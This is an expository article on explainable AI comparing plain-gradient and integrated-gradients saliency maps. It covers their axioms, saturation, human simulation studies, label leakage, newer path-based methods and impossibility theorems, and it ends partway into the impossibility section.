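# Plain gradients and integrated gradients as saliency explanations: which helps people predict a neural network?

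## Saliency maps and what it means to predict a model

A saliency map marks the parts of an input on which a neural network's output depends. For a photograph, it is usually a heat map that is bright over the pixels that mattered, and for a sentence, it is a set of coloured words. The map displays a list of numbers called feature attributions, one for each pixel or word. Two of the best-known methods for computing these numbers, plain gradients and integrated gradients, both start from the derivative of the network's output with respect to its input. Researchers have applied plain gradients to deep image networks since 2013, and three researchers at Google introduced integrated gradients in 2017.

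Suppose someone studies ten photographs, each with the label a network gave it and a saliency map, and then has to predict how the network will label an eleventh. If the maps carry real information about the network and people can absorb it, this person should predict better than someone who saw the same photographs and labels without maps. If one kind of map carries more information than the other, people who see that kind should predict better still.

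### From a score to a picture

An image classifier computes a numerical score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$ on an input image $x$, and predicts the class with the highest score. The derivative of $S_c$ with respect to a single pixel is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets brighter and the other pixels stay fixed. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the "dog" score by 0.02, the derivative is 2, and if it lowers the score by 0.02, the derivative is −2. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for all the pixels.

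The use of gradients to explain single decisions goes back to Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), who took the gradient of the probability that a classifier gives to a class in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. The sign of each entry shows whether raising that feature would raise or lower the probability, and the size shows by how much. One of their examples separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species. The explanation for an *Iris setosa* is that its petals are smaller than those of *versicolor*, while an *Iris virginica* has larger ones. A single ranking of features for the whole dataset would have hidden that difference. Baehrens and colleagues also noticed that the gradient vanishes wherever the probability is flat, which later became the main complaint against the method.

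Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the gradient to deep image networks. They began with a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = w_c^{\top}x + b_c$, where the size of each weight plainly measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it:

$$S_c(x) \approx w^{\top}x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

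This $w$ is the plain gradient, which some papers call the vanilla gradient. Large entries mark the pixels where a small change would move the score most. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network, which is about as little computation as an explanation can need. The score is the raw one, before the network converts scores into probabilities, because a class's probability can also rise when other classes' scores fall.

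A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so the gradient does too. Simonyan and colleagues dropped the signs and kept the largest of the three, which gives the brightness of the map at row $i$ and column $j$, with $k$ running over red, green and blue:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

Because these maps drop the signs, the reader cannot tell whether a bright spot pushed towards the class or away from it. The maps do tend to highlight the right object. Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in a 2013 competition and got 46.4% of images wrong, compared with 29.9% for the winner, without having trained their network on object locations. But a reader already expects the map for a photograph of a dog to highlight the dog, so seeing this may not help them predict what the network will do with the next photograph.

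The look of a saliency map depends on how it is drawn as well as on the formula behind it. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that a few pixels often have much larger gradients than the rest, which leaves the map almost entirely black, so they capped values at the 99th percentile. They also found that absolute values gave clearer maps for ordinary photographs, where a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one produce gradients of opposite sign. The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. A study that tests a saliency method on people therefore also tests how the maps were drawn.

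### Words instead of pixels

A text network represents each word as an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and the gradient contains one derivative for each number. The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives two ways to combine these derivatives into the single score per word that readers want. The first takes the length of the gradient vector, $\sqrt{\sum_i (\partial S_c/\partial x_i)^2}$. The second multiplies each derivative by the matching number in the embedding, adds up the products and takes the absolute value, $\left|\sum_i x_i\,\partial S_c/\partial x_i\right|$.

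The choice makes studies harder to compare. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021), for instance, lists the vanilla gradient as one of its methods but computes word scores by multiplying the gradient by the embedding, which other papers call input times gradient. Two text studies can therefore both report on "the gradient" after showing their readers different colours.

*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) gives an early example of a saliency map that would mislead someone trying to predict the model. Li and colleagues computed absolute gradients for three networks that classify the sentiment of film reviews. On "I hate the movie", all three networks' maps highlighted "hate". On "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network's map highlighted only the second clause, yet the network correctly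 rated the sentence very negative. The network rated the second clause alone as positive, so the first clause decided the outcome even though the map did not highlight it. Li and colleagues suspected that first derivatives are too rough an approximation for such a nonlinear function.

### Integrated gradients and the other methods

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which uses gradients at other points as well as at the input. The method starts from a reference input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image or, for text, embeddings made of zeros. It takes the gradient at many points along a straight line from the reference to the real input (20 to 300 are usually enough), averages these gradients, and multiplies the average for each feature by the difference between that feature's values in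 the real input and the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the method from a set of axioms.

They also drew the results differently. For photographs, they scaled the brightness of the original pixels by the attributions, so the important parts stay bright and the rest is dimmed. For questions in English, they coloured words red where the attribution was positive, blue where it was negative and grey where it was near zero. A plain-gradient map in the style of 2013 doesn't distinguish positive from negative values or include the original photograph. The two kinds of map therefore look different only partly because of the averaging.

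Three other methods recur in the comparisons. Input times gradient multiplies each input feature by its plain gradient. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. SmoothGrad, from Smilkov and colleagues, averages the plain gradient over many noisy copies of the input. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the last convolutional layer of an image network to produce a coarse map of regions, which is 14 by 14 cells on some common networks.

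### What a test with people can measure

Studies that show people saliency maps measure several different things under similar names. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes three basic experiments. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must say how to change the input to alter it. In a forced choice, the person sees two explanations and picks the better one.

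The natural measure of simulation is simulation accuracy, the share of inputs on which the person correctly predicts the model's output. If a network mistakes a husky for a wolf, the correct prediction is "wolf".

In the version closest to the eleventh photograph, participants don't see the map when they predict. Hase and Bansal (2020) built such a test for text and tables in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new inputs again. Any gain between the two rounds should come from the explanations. Other studies make the same comparison with a group that sees inputs and outputs but never a map. Hase and Bansal also made sure that the model was wrong on half of the test items, so that participants couldn't score well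 just by giving the true answer each time.

The design is strict and relies heavily on memory, and some participants said they struggled to remember what they had learned. A null result can therefore mean either that the explanations contained little useful information or that people forgot it. Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods, none of them gradient-based. Only one clearly improved people's predictions across both simulation tests, and only on tabular data.

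Leaving the map on screen while a person predicts the network's output makes the task easier, but sometimes only because the map gives away the answer, a problem called label leakage. Software computes each map for a particular class, normally the one the network chose. If a photograph shows a monkey and a spoon and the map highlights the spoon, the person will correctly predict "spoon" without learning how the network tells spoons from monkeys. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) devised a correction for written explanations. They measured how much an explanation helped observers predict the output, compared with seeing the input alone. They averaged this separately for examples where an observer could guess the output from the explanation alone and examples where the observer could not, then gave the two averages equal weight. They did not treat leakage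 as a fault in itself, since explanations written by people leaked the answer in about 85% of cases in one dataset and 97% in another.

Leakage can also mislead readers about the model's confidence. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, proved that a map for one class can make that class look more likely than it is, because it gives low scores to evidence against the class. Their example is a hospital note reading "denies chest pain". If "denies" is left out, a patient with a 55% chance of readmission may seem to have an 80% chance. They count integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM among the methods at risk, and the plain gradient of a class score also fits their definition. The set-up is also odd, because anyone who has a map for the network's chosen class has already run the network and could just read its answer.

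Asking people to predict the effect of an edit avoids part of this problem, because the map belongs to the original input and the question concerns an altered one. Hase and Bansal changed words in film reviews and asked people whether the model's prediction would change. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, covered part of a vehicle with a block of noise and asked whether an object detector's output would change. Their 68 participants got better at this after training, but those who trained with saliency maps (of a kind related to Grad-CAM) improved no more than those who saw only the detector's outputs.

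A good result on one of these tasks may not carry over to another. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), explanations that stay stable under small changes to the input worked best for predicting the effect of edits, while explanations that mention few features worked best for forward simulation under time pressure.

Another approach is to ask people whether they like a map, trust it, or feel that it shows them why the model answered as it did. These ratings matter to a company that wants people to use its product, but they are poor evidence of whether people can predict the model, because nobody has to commit to a prediction that could turn out wrong. Hase and Bansal checked whether ratings track how accurately people predict the model. On text, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale was associated with a change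 in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, which is compatible with no relation. Participants also gave some of their highest ratings to an explanation that combined four methods, though it produced no clear gain in accuracy.

Since then, some researchers have replaced the human predictor with a language model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked one model to predict how another would answer a follow-up question about a passage. Telling the predictor which word in the passage was most important changed its accuracy by at most about one percentage point in either direction, while telling it the most important sentence raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. These attributions came from altering the input rather than from gradients, and a language model may read explanations quite differently from a person. The results still suggest that single words,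 the usual unit of a text saliency map, may be too small to help with prediction.

### Faithful and convincing

An attribution is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model uses, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that the two must be kept separate and that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model reasons would not need the explanation. For example, the edges of an object can look appealing on a saliency map but have nothing to do with the prediction (Yang and Kim, 2019, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

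An explanation can help users perform well without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation, and they would make better decisions even though the highlights have no connection to how the model reasons.

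A complete and fully faithful explanation would let a reader predict the model on new inputs. Without one, a reader can still predict correctly by taking shortcuts. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, warns that if a model is usually right, an "explanation" that only helps the reader find the right answer will raise simulation accuracy while containing nothing about the model. A reader can also guess the model's output on familiar inputs from their resemblance to earlier examples, so the benchmark's test questions come from a different distribution than the examples from which the predictor learns.

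## The case for integrated gradients

When a network has more than enough evidence for its answer, small changes to the input may barely affect the output, even changes to the features that produced the answer. Suppose the evidence for "dog" is so strong that slightly dimming the dog's face barely changes the score. The plain gradient over the face is then close to zero and the saliency map is dark there, so a viewer may conclude that the face doesn't matter. That viewer could then wrongly predict the network's output for a photograph in which the dog has turned its head away. Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to fix this problem.

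### Saturation in a one-variable network

Their smallest example has one input and one ReLU, the function that leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into zero:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

Suppose a network has one input, $x$, and its output rises steadily from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so the plain gradient gives $x$ no credit, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Researchers call this flattening saturation. Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help, because 2 times 0 is 0.

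Integrated gradients also counts the slope on the way up. For a network $F$, an input $x$ and a reference input $x'$, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

$\alpha$ runs from 0 at the reference input to 1 at the real input. In the example, with a reference input of 0, the point at $\alpha$ is $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 while $\alpha$ is below one half and 0 afterwards, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by 2, the difference between the real and reference inputs, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

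For a real network, software replaces the integral with a sum:

1. Choose a reference input, such as a black image, and check that the network's score for it is close to zero.
2. Create $m$ intermediate inputs at equal steps along the straight line from the reference to the real input. With a black reference, these are copies of the photograph at increasing brightness.
3. Compute the gradient at each intermediate input and take the average.
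4. Multiply each feature's average by the difference between its real value and its reference value.
5. Add up all the attributions and compare the total with $F(x) - F(x')$. If the two are far apart, increase $m$ and repeat.

With five steps, the example gives slopes of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the attribution is 0.8, below the true value of 1. With 25 steps, the attribution is 0.96. The check in step 5 reveals this kind of error even when the right attributions are unknown. The usual 20 to 300 steps bring the total within 5%, though Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was so nonlinear.

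### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution should have, because they distrusted the available experiments. One common test deletes the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the score drops. But the damaged image may be unlike anything in the training data, which alone could lower the score. Another test checks whether the map falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object, which penalises a correct map if the network relies on the background. In their photograph of a cabbage butterfly, for example, the leaf also received attribution. They could not find a test that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a bad model or from the effects of damaging the image.

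**Sensitivity** requires that if the input and the reference differ in a single feature and produce different outputs, that feature receives a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient breaks this rule, as the one-variable network shows. Guided back-propagation, an image method that passes a signal back only through the ReLUs that are active at the input, also breaks it. A companion rule, often called dummy, requires a zero attribution for any feature that never affects the output. It rules out, for example, an edge detector that marks outlines in a photograph whether or not the network uses them.

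**Implementation invariance** requires that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues gave this pair:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The two networks are wired differently but always give the same output. At the input (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation give different attributions for the two networks. These methods avoid saturation by replacing derivatives with larger, discrete steps, but the chain rule doesn't hold for such steps, so the result depends on the wiring. The plain gradient, like integrated gradients, satisfies the axiom that networks with identical outputs should get identical attributions,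 since a derivative depends only on the function. The axiom matters for predicting behaviour because networks that always behave alike call for the same predictions.

**Completeness** requires the attributions to add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. Integrated gradients satisfies it because of the chain rule. As the input moves along the line, the output changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial F/\partial x_i$. Integrating this rate gives the total change in the output, and integrating each term separately gives the attributions. The plain gradient breaks completeness because its entries are slopes, which need not add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

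Because of completeness, an attribution can be read as a share of the network's score. For a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, repaired their proof of completeness for functions whose slope stays below some fixed limit. The repaired proof covers common networks, provided that the path doesn't run along a kink. For example, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along a kink in the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which has no partial derivatives anywhere on that line.

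**Linearity** requires that if a network is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. The plain gradient satisfies this, but the maps people usually see do not, because taking absolute values breaks linearity.

**Symmetry** requires two features to receive equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have the same value as each other in the input and in the reference. This rules out methods that depend on the order in which features change. For example, if we move from (0, 0) to (1, 1) on the function $x_1x_2$ by raising $x_1$ first and then $x_2$, the output rises only during the second step, so $x_2$ receives all the attribution although the two features have identical roles. The plain gradient gives them equal attributions here.

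The plain gradient therefore violates sensitivity and completeness but satisfies the other axioms. Integrated gradients satisfies all of them, but it takes more computation and requires choosing a reference input.

### Cost sharing and the claim of uniqueness

The formula for integrated gradients predates deep learning. Economists study how the participants in a joint project should divide its cost when the cost depends on everyone's demands, and Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley proposed a method in 1974. In their method, all demands grow in proportion from zero to their actual levels, and each participant pays their demand multiplied by its average marginal cost along the way. Integrated gradients is the same calculation with pixels in place of participants, the network's score in place of the cost, and zero as the reference.

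A rival rule, Shapley–Shubik, switches the features from their reference values to their input values one at a time, credits each with the resulting change in output, and averages over every possible order. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with reference (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the feature that limits the output, while Shapley–Shubik gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one result is somewhat subjective, and their main objections to Shapley–Shubik were practical. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000! possible orders, and the rule evaluates the network on images that mix pixels from the photograph and the reference, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

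Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies their axioms, setting aside averages over several paths. A path method adds up gradients along some route, straight or not, from the reference to the input. They cited a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman for the claim that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They then offered a proof that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

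Both steps had gaps. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, pointed out that Friedman's theorem is about costs and assumes that higher demands never lower the total and that nobody's share is negative. Neither assumption holds for a neural network, where a pixel can count against a class. The theorem covers only paths that never double back and averages of such paths, but without these assumptions, a path on which some feature doubles back can also satisfy all four axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues restored the result by adding an axiom that no feature may receive a negative attribution if moving features from the reference towards the input never lowers the output.

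Lerma and Lucas found the gap in the symmetry step. The axiom constrains the path only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference. Otherwise the path can bend, and they constructed one that does. They called their counterexample artificial and saw no reason to stop using the straight path.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, closed this gap by adding an axiom that attributions must stay the same when an input's units change and the model is adjusted to match, as when a temperature is converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Among path methods whose paths never double back, only integrated gradients satisfies both this axiom and symmetry. They also proved that three other sets of conditions single out the method, though one includes a rule about proportional shares that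 they admit looks more natural for dividing costs than for explaining models. Despite these corrections, *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still repeats the 2017 version of the symmetry theorem.

Integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies a chosen list of axioms, so a reader who rejects one of them has no reason to accept that it is unique. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that a single best attribution method exists.

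### What a contribution tells someone predicting the model

When only one feature differs from the reference, removing it changes the output by exactly its attribution, because completeness makes that attribution equal to the whole change in the output. When two or more features differ, removing one can change the output by a different amount, so the word "contribution" can be misleading.

A film review might contain two words of praise, either of which is enough to make the network call it positive. We can model this as $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, with (1, 1) as the input and (0, 0) as the reference. The output stops rising once the inputs sum to 1, and here they sum to 2, so both plain gradients are 0. Along the straight line from the reference to the input, both slopes are 1 until the halfway point and 0 after it, so integrated gradients gives each feature an attribution of 0.5.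 Yet removing either feature alone doesn't change the output, because $f(0, 1)$ and $f(1, 0)$ are both 1.

Two other functions have the same outputs at the input and the reference, and the same integrated gradients:

| Function | Integrated gradients at (1, 1) | Plain gradient at (1, 1) | Output at (1, 1) | Output after removing one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
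| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who sees only the integrated gradients can't tell whether either feature alone is enough, whether each adds half, or whether the network needs both. They learn that both features helped raise the output and that removing both would lower it by 1. Someone who sees only the plain gradients could correctly predict the effect of removing one feature in all three cases. But in the first case their map would be blank, and they might wrongly expect the output to stay at 1 with both features gone. Plain gradients also don't always give the effect of removing a single feature. In the one-variable network the gradient is 0, but removing the feature lowers the output by 1.

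Which method helps more therefore depends on the prediction a person has to make. Integrated gradients suits questions about what moved the output away from its value at the reference input. It is less suited to questions about the effect of a single edit when the input contains redundant evidence, which is usually plentiful in photographs and reviews. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not address interactions between features.

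### Saturation in trained networks

Toy functions can't show how much saturation matters in practice. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured it on 2,500 ImageNet photographs using Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. For each photograph, they tracked the labelled class's score along the straight line from the baseline to the photograph and recorded where it had completed 90% of its rise.

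The score levelled off early, reaching the 90% point on average after 28% of the path for Inception-v3, 38% for ResNet-50 and 49% for VGG-19. The plain gradient comes from the end of the path, well inside the flat stretch, which matches the premise of the 2017 argument.

Integrated gradients is still affected by the flat stretch, however. Miglani and colleagues split each attribution into the parts from before and after the 90% point. The later part was larger for all three networks, about 2.5 times as large for Inception-v3 and 1.7 to 1.8 times for the other two, even though it accounts for only a tenth of the change in the score. This is because the output can be flat along the path while individual pixels still have sizeable slopes, some positive and some negative, which cancel in the total but remain visible on the map. The finished map resembled the later part more than the earlier one,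 with a cosine similarity of 0.88 against 0.63 for Inception-v3, where 1 means that two maps have the same pattern.

Miglani and colleagues then compared the two parts for faithfulness. They removed pixels starting with the highest-ranked, and separately starting with the lowest-ranked, and measured the area between the two score curves. A larger area means the ranking better matches what the network uses. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 for the early part alone, 0.249 for ordinary integrated gradients and 0.157 for the flat part. The order was the same for the other two networks. The flat part also changed more when they added slight noise to the photograph.

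These results support the view that gradients from a saturated region are a poor guide to what the network uses, and that averaging along the path helps. But Miglani and colleagues did not score the plain gradient. The attribution from the flat part of the path is only an approximate substitute, because it averages many gradients and multiplies them by the pixel differences. Their results also show that standard integrated gradients includes a good deal of the noise it was supposed to avoid.

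### Better paths

Much of the later work still integrates gradients but does so along a different path. *IG2* (2024), for instance, builds a path that leaves the saturated region quickly. Two methods from 2026 illustrate the current state of this research.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to break the difference between the photograph and the reference into components. The largest components hold broad shapes and the smallest hold fine texture and noise. A straight path fades in all the components at the same rate, while the spectral path brings in the broad shapes first. This order is meant to keep fine detail from causing erratic gradients before the object is recognisable.

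*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) also changes the reference. It starts from the photograph and alters it step by step toward a point where the network gives every class the same probability. The network's uncertainty defines this goal, so nobody has to decide what an uninformative image looks like. The altered image doesn't always reach the goal, and then the attributions explain the change from wherever it stopped.

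Both papers report insertion and deletion scores. An insertion test restores pixels in order of attribution and measures how quickly the network's confidence returns, so a higher score is better. A deletion test removes pixels in the same order and measures how quickly confidence falls, so a lower score is better. The table gives ImageNet results for two networks that appear in both papers. The scores are comparable only within a paper, because Martino and Tschiatschek rescaled the confidence on each image.

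| Paper and method | ResNet-18 insertion | ResNet-18 deletion | Inception-v3 insertion | Inception-v3 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: input times gradient | 0.228 | 0.124 | 0.278 | 0.140 |
| Kim and colleagues: integrated gradients | 0.256 | 0.097 | 0.307 | 0.116 |
| Kim and colleagues: spectral path | 0.380 | 0.038 | 0.426 | 0.048 |
| Martino and Tschiatschek: integrated gradients | 0.415 | 0.178 | 0.647 | 0.271 |
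| Martino and Tschiatschek: SmoothGrad | 0.477 | 0.122 | 0.690 | 0.206 |
| Martino and Tschiatschek: FRInGe | 0.492 | 0.130 | 0.709 | 0.240 |
| Martino and Tschiatschek: blurred path | 0.563 | 0.096 | 0.758 | 0.174 |

Integrated gradients beat input times gradient on both scores in all nine combinations of the three datasets and three networks that Kim and colleagues tested. This is the most consistent evidence here that integrating along the path improves the ranking of pixels. But neither paper's comparison includes the plain gradient. Multiplying by the pixel values can reorder the pixels, so the worse results for input times gradient don't show how the plain gradient would have done.

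SmoothGrad is the method closest to the plain gradient in Martino and Tschiatschek's comparison. It has no reference input and breaks completeness, yet it beat standard integrated gradients on both scores for all six networks. Satisfying the axioms evidently doesn't guarantee a better ranking. The best scores went to an older variant of integrated gradients whose path gradually sharpens a blurred photograph. Martino and Tschiatschek suspect that it had an advantage because their test also replaced pixels with blurred ones. FRInGe did best on a different score, which depends on the size of the attributions as well as their order.

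The choice of reference can matter as much as the choice of method. Kim and colleagues measured the insertion score minus the deletion score on ResNet-18. For ordinary integrated gradients, this difference rose from 0.156 with a black reference to 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. Switching from input times gradient to integrated gradients raised it much less, from 0.104 to 0.159.

All these figures come from the kind of test that Sundararajan and colleagues rejected in 2017. Kim and colleagues partly addressed that objection by retraining a network on images without the highest-ranked pixels, so that it was familiar with damaged images. Removing the half of the pixels that the spectral method ranked highest cut accuracy to about 30%, lower than with any other method tested. Kim and colleagues caution that the mathematical argument for their path doesn't guarantee faithful attributions.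 In a small trial on text, the spectral ordering didn't help.

### From a well-behaved attribution to a better-informed person

Each axiom relates a function to a list of numbers. To help someone predict the network, a picture of those numbers has to preserve the information in them, and the person has to learn something from one input that holds for another. The axioms cover neither step. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 attributions, and no viewer can check by eye that they add up to the score. Later impossibility theorems also limit what complete and linear methods can reveal about a model's behaviour.

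Sundararajan and colleagues gave examples of people learning something from the attributions. In the molecule study, they noticed that several atoms received identical attributions despite having different neighbours. This led them to a flaw in the design of another network, which treated all such atoms alike. In a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, the attributions showed that "total number" pointed the network to a numeric answer and the name "charles" pointed it to a yes/no answer. Few people would guess the effect of "charles" from the questions alone.

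The "charles" example comes closest to what a prediction test measures. Someone who has seen the name highlighted in one question could reasonably expect it to push the network towards classifying the next question that contains it as yes/no. But the people who made these discoveries were experts who could take their time, and no comparison group worked from plain gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues did not test whether ordinary readers would spot the pattern, or whether a plain-gradient map would have highlighted the same word.

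## The case for the plain gradient

People who want to anticipate a model often ask what would happen if the input were slightly different. A loan applicant may wonder whether a small pay rise would improve their score. A developer may wonder whether a classifier would become less confident if the watermark in the corner of a photograph were a little fainter. The gradient answers such questions directly, and it also covers small changes to several features at once. If each feature $i$ changes by a small amount $h_i$, the output of a model $f$ changes by about

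$$\sum_i h_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrated gradients averages the slope at the input with slopes along the rest of the path to the reference input. Nobody can recover the slope at the input from that average, so the method can mislead someone who wants to predict the effect of a small change to the input.

### A curve with two correct explanations

The output of the one-input model $f(x) = 2x - x^2$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to a peak of 1 at $x = 1$ and then falls. At $x = 1.5$, the plain gradient, $2 - 2x$, gives $x$ a negative score of −1. Integrated gradients, with a reference input of 0, gives it a positive score of $f(1.5) - f(0) = 0.75 - 0 = 0.75$.

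The table shows what happens as $x$ falls from 1.5. The fourth column multiplies the change in $x$ by the gradient. The last column instead uses 0.5 per unit of $x$, the rate a reader would get by spreading the +0.75 evenly over the distance to the reference.

| New value of $x$ | Output | Actual change in output | Change expected from the gradient | Change expected from integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
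| 1.4 | 0.84 | +0.09 | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | +0.25 | +0.50 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | +1.00 | −0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.75 | +1.50 | −0.75 |

Lowering $x$ to 1 raises the output, as the gradient indicates. Lowering it to 0 removes the output, which matches integrated gradients exactly. The output is back to 0.75 at $x = 0.5$, so someone who relies on the gradient predicts the right direction for any reduction smaller than 1, and someone who relies on integrated gradients does so for any larger reduction. Only the gradient helps with increases in $x$. The path from the reference stops at 1.5, and a reader who took +0.75 to mean that increasing $x$ raises the output would be wrong, since the output at $x = 2$ is 0.

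Integrated gradients also depends on the reference. For the same model and input, the attribution is 0 with a reference of 0.5 and −0.25 with a reference of 1. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) describes the same effect in simulations, where a feature that matters with one reference can become irrelevant with another because each reference sets up a different comparison. The plain gradient doesn't use a reference, so at 1.5 it is −1 in both cases.

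### Local questions and whole-prediction questions

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) named this difference by separating local from global attribution methods. A local method describes how the output responds to tiny changes around the input. A global method describes a feature's effect on the output compared with a reference. Both kinds explain a single prediction, so "global" can mislead, and "whole-prediction" is a clearer name for the second kind.

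The two questions can have different answers even for a linear model, where saturation plays no part. For example, a model might predict a café's daily takings as £3 for each cup of coffee plus £20 for each lunch. If the café sells 100 coffees and 2 lunches on Monday, the prediction is £340. Integrated gradients with a reference of zero sales gives coffee 300 and lunches 40, so coffee accounts for most of the prediction. The gradient gives coffee 3 and lunches 20, so one more lunch would add far more than one more coffee. Both rankings are correct. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) recommends comparing local explanations with each other and global ones with each other, since a gradient must be multiplied by the input to estimate a change in the output.

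*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) points out that attribution methods are all supposed to identify the features important for a prediction, yet they give very different results, so they cannot all formalize the same idea of importance. A person who has to predict a model's behavior needs to know which idea a map represents, but many arguments over which method is better leave this out.

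Changing an input also differs from changing the world. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) separates attribution, which divides one prediction among its features, from the causal question of how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature. Gradient-based attributions have a causal interpretation only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. For example, a pay rise usually increases an applicant's savings too, but the derivative with respect to income holds savings fixed. The gradient therefore describes how the model would respond to a slightly altered form, which may differ from its response after the applicant had spent a year in a better-paid job. The altered form is the right comparison for someone predicting the model's response to an edited input.

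### The impossibility theorem

The curve above might be a rare case, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024) that even careful reading of integrated gradients cannot rule such cases out. Their result applies to every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP, a popular method that switches features between reference and input values in different orders and averages the effects.

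They treat reading an explanation as a hypothesis test about an input $x$, a feature $j$ and a neighbourhood that extends a distance $\delta$ on either side of $x_j$. The null hypothesis might be that the model's output stays constant as feature $j$ moves within the neighbourhood, and the alternative that it varies noticeably. This version suits a developer checking whether an image classifier uses a watermark. Another version, which suits the loan applicant, tests whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. A test is any rule that takes the attributions and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis.

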